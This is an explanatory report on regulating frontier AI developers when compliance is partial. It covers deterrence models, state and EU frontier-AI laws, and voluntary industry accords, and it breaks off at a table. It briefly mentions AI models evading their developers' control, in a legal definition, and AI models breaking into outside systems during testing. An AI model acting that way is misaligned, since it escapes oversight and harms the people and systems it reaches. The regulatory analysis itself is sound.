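# How governments steer frontier AI developers when compliance is only partial

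## What partial compliance is and how it differs from failure

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Legislators usually identify them by how much computation they use to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

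Governments have many reasons to want influence over these companies, from national security to jobs, but the recent state laws focus on catastrophe. SB 53, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. It is more practical for a government to regulate the handful of companies that make such models than their millions of users, because the companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and they see the test results first.

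External pressure is any penalty or benefit that a government attaches to a developer's conduct, by law or otherwise. Examples include fines, government contracts, export orders and the prospect of a harsher law. Such pressure seldom gets a government everything it wants. Compliance is partial when some developers follow a rule and others do not, or when all of them follow it incompletely or late. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developers would have done without the rule.

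### Coverage, depth and timing

Compliance can fall short in coverage, depth or timing. Coverage is the share of the relevant developers that follow a rule. Depth is how much of the rule a given developer follows. Timing is when the developer starts following it, compared with the deadline.

Suppose a rule requires five developers to run ten safety tests before each release. Four of them comply to some extent, so coverage is 80 percent. Each of the four runs six of the ten tests, so depth is 60 percent. All four start three months late, so they comply for only nine months of the first year, or 75 percent. The result is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36, a little over a third of the testing the rule required for that year.

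The multiplication is crude because it assumes that every developer is equally dangerous, every test is equally useful and releases are spread evenly over the year. If the fifth developer has the riskiest model, or the four skipped tests are the ones that would have found a problem, 36 percent is too high.

A bigger problem with the figure is that it doesn't measure what the rule achieved. If the four developers were already running six tests each before anyone proposed the rule, it changed nothing, but if they were running none, it produced the whole 36 percent. The same four developers would also have scored 100 percent for depth, without changing their behavior, if the legislature had asked for six tests instead of ten.

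### Compliance and effectiveness

In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the legal scholar Raustiala (2000) bases his analysis on the distinction between compliance and effectiveness. He defines compliance as conformity between an actor's behaviour and a rule, whatever the reason for it, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule causes desired changes in behaviour. He separates both from implementation, which is the work of passing laws, setting up agencies and enforcing the rules. An actor can comply without any implementation if the rule happens to match what it already does.

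His example of high compliance with low effectiveness is whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level the industry wanted. Reported compliance was nearly perfect (evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data), but the quotas changed almost nothing. Similarly, the former Soviet states met many of their environmental commitments in the 1990s because economic collapse had shut down their factories.

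The American Clean Air Act is the reverse case. Los Angeles failed to meet the federal standards for decades, but its air improved. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days a year, while the estimate for 1999 was under 60. Raustiala concedes that other factors may have contributed, but few people would conclude from the city's violations that the Act did nothing. Similarly, most drivers break speed limits, but the limits still hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, though many of the fast drivers came from out of state.

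Raustiala deliberately kept his definition of effectiveness modest, leaving out whether a rule solves the underlying problem because too many other things affect that. This omission matters for AI because a developer could do everything a rule requires without reducing the danger. Effectiveness should therefore be defined more widely, as how far a rule changes behaviour or lowers risk, which it can do substantially even if no developer fully complies. A rule fails when it does neither, and this can happen even if every developer complies.

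Effectiveness is harder to judge than compliance in practice, because an inspector can observe compliance but nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the rule. Courts also fine companies for violations, not for the ineffectiveness of statutes. Raustiala accepts both points. More compliance with a well-designed rule is better, other things being equal, and measuring effectiveness requires either a natural experiment like Montana's or an explicit guess about what would have happened without the rule. That guess may be poor, but relying on a compliance rate alone means assuming, without saying so, that the rule's subjects do everything they now do because of the rule.

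### When high compliance shows that a rule asked for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, pushed the point further. They were answering a group of scholars, whom they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. The managerial school inferred that consultation, technical help and transparency work better than enforcement. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding and rejected the inference. Their argument goes roughly like this:

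1. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
2. Treaties differ in how far they require a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. (Downs and colleagues call this the "depth of cooperation". It is a property of the rule, so "demandingness" is a safer word here, where depth describes how much of a rule a developer carries out.)
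3. Where each side gains by cheating while the other keeps its word, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the treaty becomes more demanding.
4. So a more demanding treaty needs a heavier punishment behind it.
5. If states are unwilling or unable to punish, they will tend to settle for undemanding treaties, and they will keep them.

High compliance with little enforcement could mean that enforcement is unnecessary, or that it is essential but states have avoided every agreement that needed it. We cannot determine which from the compliance rate.

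In one illustration, a school board member has cut her district's music budget. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

The third and fourth premises rest on a model of two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. If one cheats, the other responds by abandoning the agreement for some number of periods. Cheating leaves a state worse off if the benefits it loses during the punishment exceed its one-time gain. The model values a benefit one period away at 95 percent of the same benefit today, so a cheating state loses 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85 periods' worth of benefits from two periods of punishment, and 19 from a punishment that never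 ends. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to hold, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the particular utility functions chosen. The more useful result is the general pattern that small commitments need little enforcement, while ambitious ones may be impossible to enforce.

Downs and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but uneven. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet strategic arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction, and the second round allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both fit the theory, but the later START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions, fits less well. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system used as the baseline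 had disappeared. That is reasonable, but it shows that their argument depends heavily on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

The selection problem applies fully to voluntary accords with AI companies but less to laws. A treaty binds only governments that consent to it, while a legislature can impose a law on a company that opposes it. The problem still affects laws because legislators can weaken bills before passing them. Amendments to California's SB 53, for example, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis.

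Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state judges the developer against it. The law lists the topics a framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators wrote into the law that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, so a report that every large developer had published one would be weak evidence that SB 53 had changed anything.

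It would still have some value as evidence. According to the same finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the law requires something new of those that were not. For developers that already publish, the rule changes nothing today, but it would have an effect if one of them later wanted to stop.

The main reply to Downs and colleagues is that an undemanding rule can build the institutions that a stricter one will need. They partly accept this, writing that cooperation "may begin with agreements that require little enforcement". Raustiala similarly describes domestic regulatory standards as often the opening position in a long negotiation between regulator and regulated, in which both sides expect violations. World trade law followed something like this path. Under the original postwar agreement, the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling,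 and members used formal sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which grew out of it, made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues think this history supports their own view, since the demands and the punishments rose together. Both readings seem partly right, because starting small worked but going further required penalties.

The state AI laws differ in how well they provide for tightening an easy rule later. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law every year from 2027, but only its definitions of who is covered. The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, funds it through charges on large developers, and lets it write rules and consider additional reporting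 requirements. That office could make an easy rule harder without a new statute. California has no equivalent, and SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a low standard there could stay low.

### Four invented developers

Take a rule that asks each developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, and four companies that respond differently.

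Alder publishes an excellent plan and ignores it. A regulator who counts published plans will record full compliance. Measured by depth, Alder has done only the easy half of the job, and the effect on risk is close to zero. It has also broken the law, because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. But someone has to discover the violation, most likely an employee, so it matters that the law protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a danger or a violation. The published plan helps in one way, by giving that employee something definite to compare with what the company does.

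Birch follows the plan in full, six months late. The harm depends on what happens during the delay. The public loses little if Birch releases nothing in those six months, but if it releases its most capable model in the second month, the assessment arrives after the release decision it should have informed. Incident reports lose their usefulness even faster. California allows 15 days to file one and New York allows 72 hours. A report that comes half a year late may help researchers but is no use to an emergency service.

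Cedar refuses to sign anything but follows the rule in full. It counts as a holdout on a list of signatories, but it complies by Raustiala's definition because its behaviour conforms to the rule. Whether the rule was effective depends on Cedar's motives. The rule changed Cedar's behaviour if Cedar matched its competitors because customers had come to expect it or because it feared a mandatory version, but not if Cedar would have done the same anyway. Cedar is mostly a future risk, because it can stop following the rule at any time without breaking a promise.

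Dogwood withdraws its product from the jurisdiction instead of changing it. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a complete withdrawal would not breach it. With four of five developers following the rule, coverage is 80 percent, but once Dogwood leaves, a regulator who counts only developers still in the market will report 100 percent. The rule has changed Dogwood's behaviour, but whether this is the change the legislature wanted depends on the harm it had in mind. Withdrawal protects local users from a faulty product but does much less against a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, which can start anywhere the model is still on sale.

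### The main regimes as of December 2026

The table sets out the five regimes discussed most often in the rest of this report. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a wider class than frontier models, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California and New York now use the same thresholds and the same maximum penalty for a first violation, partly because New York weakened its law. Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that an amendment cut the state's maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, some duties, including incident reports, apply to every frontier developer, but the main civil penalties apply only to large ones.

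Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Legislators modelled it substantially on the two earlier laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the staggered start dates.

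The White House Accord on Super Intelligence differs in that no statute backs the companies' promises. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the companies had agreed to police themselves.

| Regime | Who must comply | Core duty | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market; extra duties where a model poses systemic risk | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise training data; for systemic risk, also evaluate, mitigate, secure and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
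| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
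| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; framework and audit duties only for large ones | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; undergo an annual independent audit | Civil penalties, with a separate ceiling for later violations; only the attorney general can sue | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as signatories | Maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

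## When breaking a rule costs less than following it

Whether these penalties are large or small depends on how much compliance costs. The standard way to compare the two comes from the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

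In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, Heyes (2000) considers firms that treat fines as a cost of doing business. Such a firm complies if the cost of compliance, c, is no more than p × F, where p is the probability that the regulator catches and punishes a violation and F is the penalty.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and would spend $300 million a year to comply with a safety-testing duty. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, the EU's maximum, would be $1.2 billion. If the regulator always imposes the maximum, the developer complies only if p, the chance of being caught, is at least 25 percent. If the regulator usually imposes a tenth of that, or $120 million, the developer is better off violating the rule even when it is certain to be caught.

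If a duty costs $300 million to follow, a penalty of $1 million per violation, as in California, would match that cost only after 300 violations, even if every violation were detected. California's actual duties probably cost far less, since each developer writes its own plan, so a small penalty may be enough to enforce them.

The condition also predicts how many developers will comply. For example, the duty might cost five developers of the same size $50 million, $150 million, $250 million, $500 million and $1 billion. If p is 25 percent, the expected fine is $300 million and three of them comply. If p doubles, the fourth complies too, but the fifth doesn't comply until p passes 83 percent. The fifth developer's cost may be the highest because its model needs the most work to make safe.

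Once a firm has decided to violate a rule, the size of the violation depends only on how much each further breach adds to the penalty. Heyes calls this the principle of marginal deterrence. Under a flat fine, a developer that skips one of ten required tests faces no extra penalty for skipping the other nine.

### Early release and orders to withdraw

The cost of compliance includes the profit a developer loses while it waits. Suppose the tests delay a new model by two months, and the model would earn $500 million a month in extra profit. The delay then costs $1 billion and the tests cost $300 million, so c is $1.3 billion. That is more than the maximum fine, so the fine would not make this developer comply even if detection were certain.

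The $1 billion loss is an upper estimate if every rival has to run the same tests, because customers have no better product to switch to and some of the profit is delayed rather than lost. If one rival ignores the rule, the others face the full loss, so one developer's violation can raise the cost of compliance for the rest.

An order to withdraw the model deals with this problem more directly. Suppose the developer releases without testing, and after one month the regulator orders the model off the market until the tests are done. The developer gains one month of early sales, then loses two months while it runs the tests. It ends up with as many months on sale as if it had complied, and it still has to pay for the tests. If the order lasts six months, it costs the developer $3 billion in profit, two and a half times the maximum fine. Unlike a fixed penalty, which matters less as the developer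 earns more, this loss grows with the value of the model.

A withdrawal order has to come quickly, though. A year of unlawful sales may win customers who stay, and no order can recall a model already published for anyone to download. Regulators may also hesitate to use an order that cuts off millions of users who did nothing wrong. If the developer expects them to hesitate, it will consider a withdrawal order much less likely than a fine, so the larger sanction may deter less.

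### The limits of larger fines

If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of p and F. Becker noticed that a government could then save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. In the first example above, a 1 percent chance of a $30 billion fine would deter as well as a 25 percent chance of a $1.2 billion fine, and the regulator could do a twenty-fifth of the inspections.

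Governments rarely set penalties this high. Statutes cap them, severe penalties look arbitrary when they are rarely imposed, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Becker also mentioned that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems too harsh, so raising the penalty can make conviction less likely.

Firms can also spend money to reduce the fine. Heyes describes a model by the economist Kambhu in which a firm can lower its penalty by complying more or by paying lawyers. If $50 million of legal work would halve a $1.2 billion fine, being caught costs $650 million in total, and the p needed to enforce the $300 million duty rises from 25 to 46 percent. In Kambhu's model, a stricter standard can even make a violator behave worse, because a larger fine increases the return on legal spending. This result depends on a particular formula for the penalty, so it is only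 a possibility. But litigation was common in American environmental law, where a head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once complained that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court.

Heavy penalties can discourage reporting when rules rely on companies to disclose their own failures, as the state AI laws do with safety incidents. In Heyes's example, an oil tanker captain facing a very heavy penalty for a spill may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil to his ship, which delays the clean-up. The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to be well above the penalty for having one. Reduced penalties can also encourage firms to come forward, but Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) found in *Profitable Misconduct* that where deterrence is already weak, discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase harm by making misconduct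 more profitable. They also found that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, even when it targets the managers personally.

The fines regulators impose can be much smaller than what a company gains by breaking the rules. *Profiting from Pollution* gives the example of ASARCO, an American copper company that put off spending $150 million on compliance for 14 years. An EPA rule of thumb values such delays at 5 percent a year, which puts ASARCO's gain at $147 million, or $133.5 million after penalties. The 5 percent is crude, but it would have to be about ten times too high for the penalties to cancel the gain.

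### Harrington's model of the watched group

Firms comply surprisingly often even when penalties are tiny. Heyes reports that Connecticut's environmental regulators found about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. The expected penalty for a known violation was therefore under $6. Yet American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time.

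The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. His model goes like this:

1. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly or not at all, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines as heavily as the law allows.
2. When inspectors catch a firm in the lenient group violating, they move it to the watched group.
3. When a firm in the watched group passes an inspection, it has some chance of moving back.
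4. Each firm chooses whatever behaviour costs it least in the long run.

Firms with low compliance costs always comply, and firms with very high costs never do. Firms in between break the rules while they are in the lenient group and comply while they are in the watched group so they can leave it.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) uses numbers that make this easy to check, treated here as millions of dollars. Compliance costs a firm $200 million per round. Firms in the lenient group face a 20 percent chance of inspection and a $50 million fine, while firms in the watched group face a 50 percent chance and a $300 million fine. A watched firm that passes inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group. Firms value the next round at 90 percent of the current one.

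A firm that looked only at the current round would never comply, because the expected fine in the watched group is 0.5 × 300 = 150, which is less than the 200 it costs to comply. But complying also gives a watched firm a 45 percent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the lenient group. For a firm in the watched group, the total long-run cost is 2,000 if it always complies, 1,500 if it never complies, and about 877 if it complies only while watched, so it chooses the last option. It then spends an average of 5 rounds in the lenient group for every 2.2 in the watched group, and so complies about 31 percent of the time.

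The regulator can improve on this by making the watched group harder to leave. If the chance of leaving after a passed inspection falls from 90 to 25 percent, complying while watched is still worthwhile, and the firm now complies about 62 percent of the time. At 10 percent, leaving is so unlikely that the firm stops trying and never complies.

Harrington's scheme can also secure compliance when a certain fine would not. With the original 90 percent chance of return, a firm in the watched group will comply at any cost up to about 352. If compliance cost 320, a firm sure to be fined 300 in every round it broke the rule would pay the fine, but under Harrington's scheme it would comply while watched.

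Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates, who earned money according to their choices. With the original numbers, students violated 89 percent of the time in the lenient group and 37 percent in the watched group, while the model predicts 100 and zero. The model also predicts that cutting the chance of returning to the lenient group to 10 percent would raise violations in the watched group from zero to 100 percent, but they rose only from 37 to 49. Cason and Gangadharan attribute these gaps to mistakes, which were less common when they cost students more, and found no sign that risk aversion was responsible.

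The EPA does something similar when it classes some air polluters as high-priority violators. In their working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this category in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it had another minor release the next year, regulators doubled the fine. The refinery left the category in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimate that the status itself was as costly to the average plant as an extra fine of $10,900 every quarter.

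In the published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) calculate that without this kind of enforcement, the same total fines would leave pollution damage 164 percent higher. Keeping damage constant without it would require 519 percent more in fines. Both figures come from simulations that assume plants minimise their costs, so they don't test whether plants actually do. If they do, the results suggest that how a regulator distributes its fines greatly affects pollution damage.

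In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's result depends on firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that it isn't clear that a regulator short of resources should treat frequent violators more harshly than occasional ones.

*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) explains the same puzzle differently. Suppose a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to follow, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in exchange for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20, and it now follows one rule instead of none. The same offer would be a mistake with a firm that was willing to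 follow both rules.

### Would this work for ten AI developers?

Harrington's scheme saves inspections, which matters when a regulator has too many firms to watch. Blundell and colleagues' data, for example, cover roughly 80,000 industrial plants at a time. But there are perhaps ten frontier developers, and a regulator could plausibly inspect all of them.

In the example above, with a 25 percent chance of return, the regulator would inspect about four of ten developers each round, and about six would be complying. If it dropped the two groups and gave every developer a two-thirds chance of inspection with a fine of 300, the expected fine would be 200 and all ten would have reason to comply. The regulator would gain four more compliant developers for about three more inspections per round, which seems clearly worth it for an industry of ten.

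Putting all ten developers in the watched group permanently and leaving everything else unchanged would be a mistake, however. At a 50 percent chance of inspection, the expected fine is 150, and no developer would pay 200 to comply without the prospect of leaving the group. Permanent watching works only if it makes punishment likely enough that the expected fine alone exceeds the cost of complying.

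A regulator also has to find violations. Heyes's work suggests that more frequent inspections can encourage firms to make their operations harder to inspect, while more thorough ones encourage transparency. If an AI company's staff decide which test results and internal models inspectors see, ten superficial visits may be less useful than one visit by people who can run their own tests.

If a fine is too low, more inspections won't make firms comply. Harrington's scheme can help a little, but its effect is limited. The most a firm can gain by leaving the watched group is to escape every future fine. If it values each round at 90 percent of the one before, a fine in every round forever is worth ten fines today. A $1 million penalty could therefore enforce a duty costing at most $10 million per round, however the regulator arranged its groups. To enforce a more expensive duty, the regulator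 would have to impose something other than fines on watched firms, such as a slower route to market.

The scheme tolerates violations by design, which is the bigger objection to using it for AI. That may be acceptable for many pollutants, since a plant that complies 62 percent of the time does less damage than one that never complies. But a single untested release may be enough to cause the catastrophes that the state laws target. A regulator that has the resources to check every major release shouldn't reward developers with a lenient period.

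### Other reasons to comply

Firms also care about their reputations, and about employees and customers who won't tolerate dishonesty. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack (2014) reviewed the evidence from pollution, workplace safety and taxes, and concluded that inspections and sanctions deter violations but that deterrence "cannot fully explain all patterns of environmental behavior". Heyes notes that statistical models of self-reporting usually predict some honest reports even without enforcement.

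A popular rule of thumb from the American official Chester Bowles is that 20 percent of firms will always comply, 5 percent will try to evade, and the other 75 percent will comply as long as they think the evaders will get caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles based this on experience and that no systematic research supports the percentages. The general idea is plausible, but even accurate percentages would be of little use with ten developers, since 5 percent of ten is half a company.

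These motives can be added to Becker's condition. If exposure would also cost the $40 billion developer $2 billion in lost business, the total sanction is $3.2 billion, and the p needed to enforce the $300 million duty falls from 25 percent to about 9 percent. Reputational damage still depends on someone discovering the violation, but employees often know about it before any inspector does. An engineer who refuses to sign off on an untested model can make violating harder even when p is zero. The strength of this pressure probably varies a lot between developers, and those that habitually ignore such objections are also likely to be the ones that most need regulating.

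Heyes mentions a theory that coercion can weaken people's voluntary motives. If so, a small fine might be worse than none. The Connecticut figures are weak evidence that goodwill is enough, because they rest on doubtful measurements. Regulators normally record a plant as compliant unless they can show otherwise, so some of the puzzling compliance may never have happened. A 1979 government report estimated that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

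In another early study that Heyes cites, a White House council estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources broke air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11 percent of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10 percent of the standard. Fines of a few hundred dollars can hardly explain why firms stayed that close to the limits.

### When AI makes compliance cheaper

A government can also get more compliance by lowering c, the cost of complying. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems will increasingly do compliance work, including running safety evaluations, compiling transparency reports, monitoring for incidents and notifying regulators. If automation cut the cost of the $300 million duty to $100 million, the p needed for a $1.2 billion fine to match that cost would fall from 25 percent to about 8 percent.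 In the example of five developers with different costs, cutting each cost to a third would raise the number that comply from three to four without more enforcement. The fifth would still not comply, because its cost would fall from $1 billion to about $333 million, slightly more than the expected fine of $300 million.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators could write "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. Such a rule would be easier on small companies, which find fixed compliance costs harder to bear. But the public goes without the rule's protection until the trigger is met, and the capabilities that make compliance cheap may arrive together with the ones that make models dangerous. Somebody also has to decide when the trigger has been met, and developers would have an interest in arguing that it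 hasn't.

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will remain. They distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. AI can write a report on a dangerous capability for almost nothing, but the developer still has to remove the capability or give up the sales. If faster testing cut the two-month delay in the earlier example to two weeks, the delay would cost about $250 million instead of $1 billion. That would save more than making the tests themselves free.

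The same systems also make it cheaper to look compliant. A developer could use them to produce a convincing safety plan that nobody follows, and an agency that reads documents by hand would struggle to notice. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend that regulators automate their oversight too, which would raise p while c falls.

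## Voluntary commitments made under the threat of law

Fines and inspections affect a company once a rule exists, but companies also change their behaviour beforehand, hoping to avoid a rule or influence what it says. The prospect of a binding law is a legislative threat when it has this effect. Such a threat requires few government resources, since nobody has to inspect or prosecute, but it works only while companies believe the law might pass.

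*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a firm negotiating over a voluntary measure. If they fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability q. If the law would cost the firm L, refusing costs it q × L on average, so a firm that cares only about its expected costs will accept any voluntary measure that costs no more than q × L.

If a safety law would cost a developer $300 million a year and the developer thinks it has a 30 percent chance of passing, the developer will accept up to $90 million a year of voluntary effort. If an accident doubles the chance to 60 percent, the ceiling rises to $180 million. If the president then promises a veto and the chance falls to 10 percent, the ceiling drops to $30 million, and a developer already spending $90 million has reason to cut that by two thirds. Proposing a harsher law doesn't necessarily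 raise the ceiling, because harsher laws are harder to pass. A law that would cost the developer $600 million a year but has a 10 percent chance of passing supports only $60 million a year of effort.

The government also has a minimum it will accept. If it waits, it has a 30 percent chance of getting $300 million worth of safety work, or $90 million on average. Companies that can choose their own methods may provide the same protection for less. If they can do it for two thirds of the cost, $60 million of voluntary work is as good for the government as waiting, and any deal between $60 million and $90 million suits both sides. The deal will be worth $90 million if the government can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and closer to $60 million if the industry drafts the text itself.

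Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could strengthen or weaken environmental protection, depending partly on bargaining power and the strength of the threat of legislation. In their model, even a weak threat can produce an agreement, so a signed agreement is a poor guide to how much the companies gave up.

The model assumes that an agreement removes the threat. An American president can't promise this on behalf of Congress or fifty state legislatures. If signing an accord only lowers q from 0.3 to 0.2, the developer saves $30 million on average and will spend no more than that on the accord.

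Each developer also has an incentive to let the others volunteer. Suppose six developers face the $300 million law, and each one that volunteers lowers q by 0.05 for all six. Together they can eliminate the threat, which is worth $90 million to each. But a developer's own participation saves it only 0.05 × 300 = $15 million, so it won't spend more than that. If the government makes clear that one refusal ends the deal, however, each developer's participation is worth the full $90 million to it.

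### Evidence from plastics and chemicals

Political scientists call a state's ability to impose binding rules the "shadow of hierarchy". In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for it. In 2000, for example, while the European Commission was considering measures against PVC, the industry launched Vinyl 2010, a ten-year programme that promised to phase out certain additives and recycle more waste. Such case studies can show that promises followed a threat, but they are less good at showing how much the industries would have done anyway, since environmental groups were also campaigning against PVC.

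Firms may not keep promises they make under the threat of law. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies had reason to expect tougher regulation. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) measured the programme's results at about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that facilities reported to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation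 is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can join to improve their reputation without doing the work.

This comparison of Responsible Care members with non-members was not an experiment, and the two groups differed from the start. It would also miss any rise in standards that the program brought about across the whole industry. Still, the result counts against the expectation that a pledge will enforce itself. A poor performer is easier to identify in an accord among six AI companies than in an association with well over a hundred members, but only if outsiders can see what each company has done.

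### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

President Biden's White House obtained the first major American pledges. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside testers, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

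That October, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Law seemed to be starting to replace the pledges, but President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, covered more of the world. The first 16 signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

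A published document with a deadline is easier to check than a promise to invest in research, although each company still chose its own thresholds. (A later section covers how well the companies kept these promises.)

### What the White House Accord asks for

By May 2026 the Trump administration had become more worried about what new models could do and was negotiating with the companies that made them. Axios, citing sources at top AI companies, reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Evidence of a legislative threat is rarely this direct, but the sources were anonymous, and the companies had another motive for cooperating, which was to get defensive cyber tools to the people who needed them.

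The first result was an executive order in June asking developers to give the government early access to their models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico described as a victory for the industry.

Then, over the summer, AI models broke into outside systems during testing. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters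 report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the dates.

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Milestones set on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
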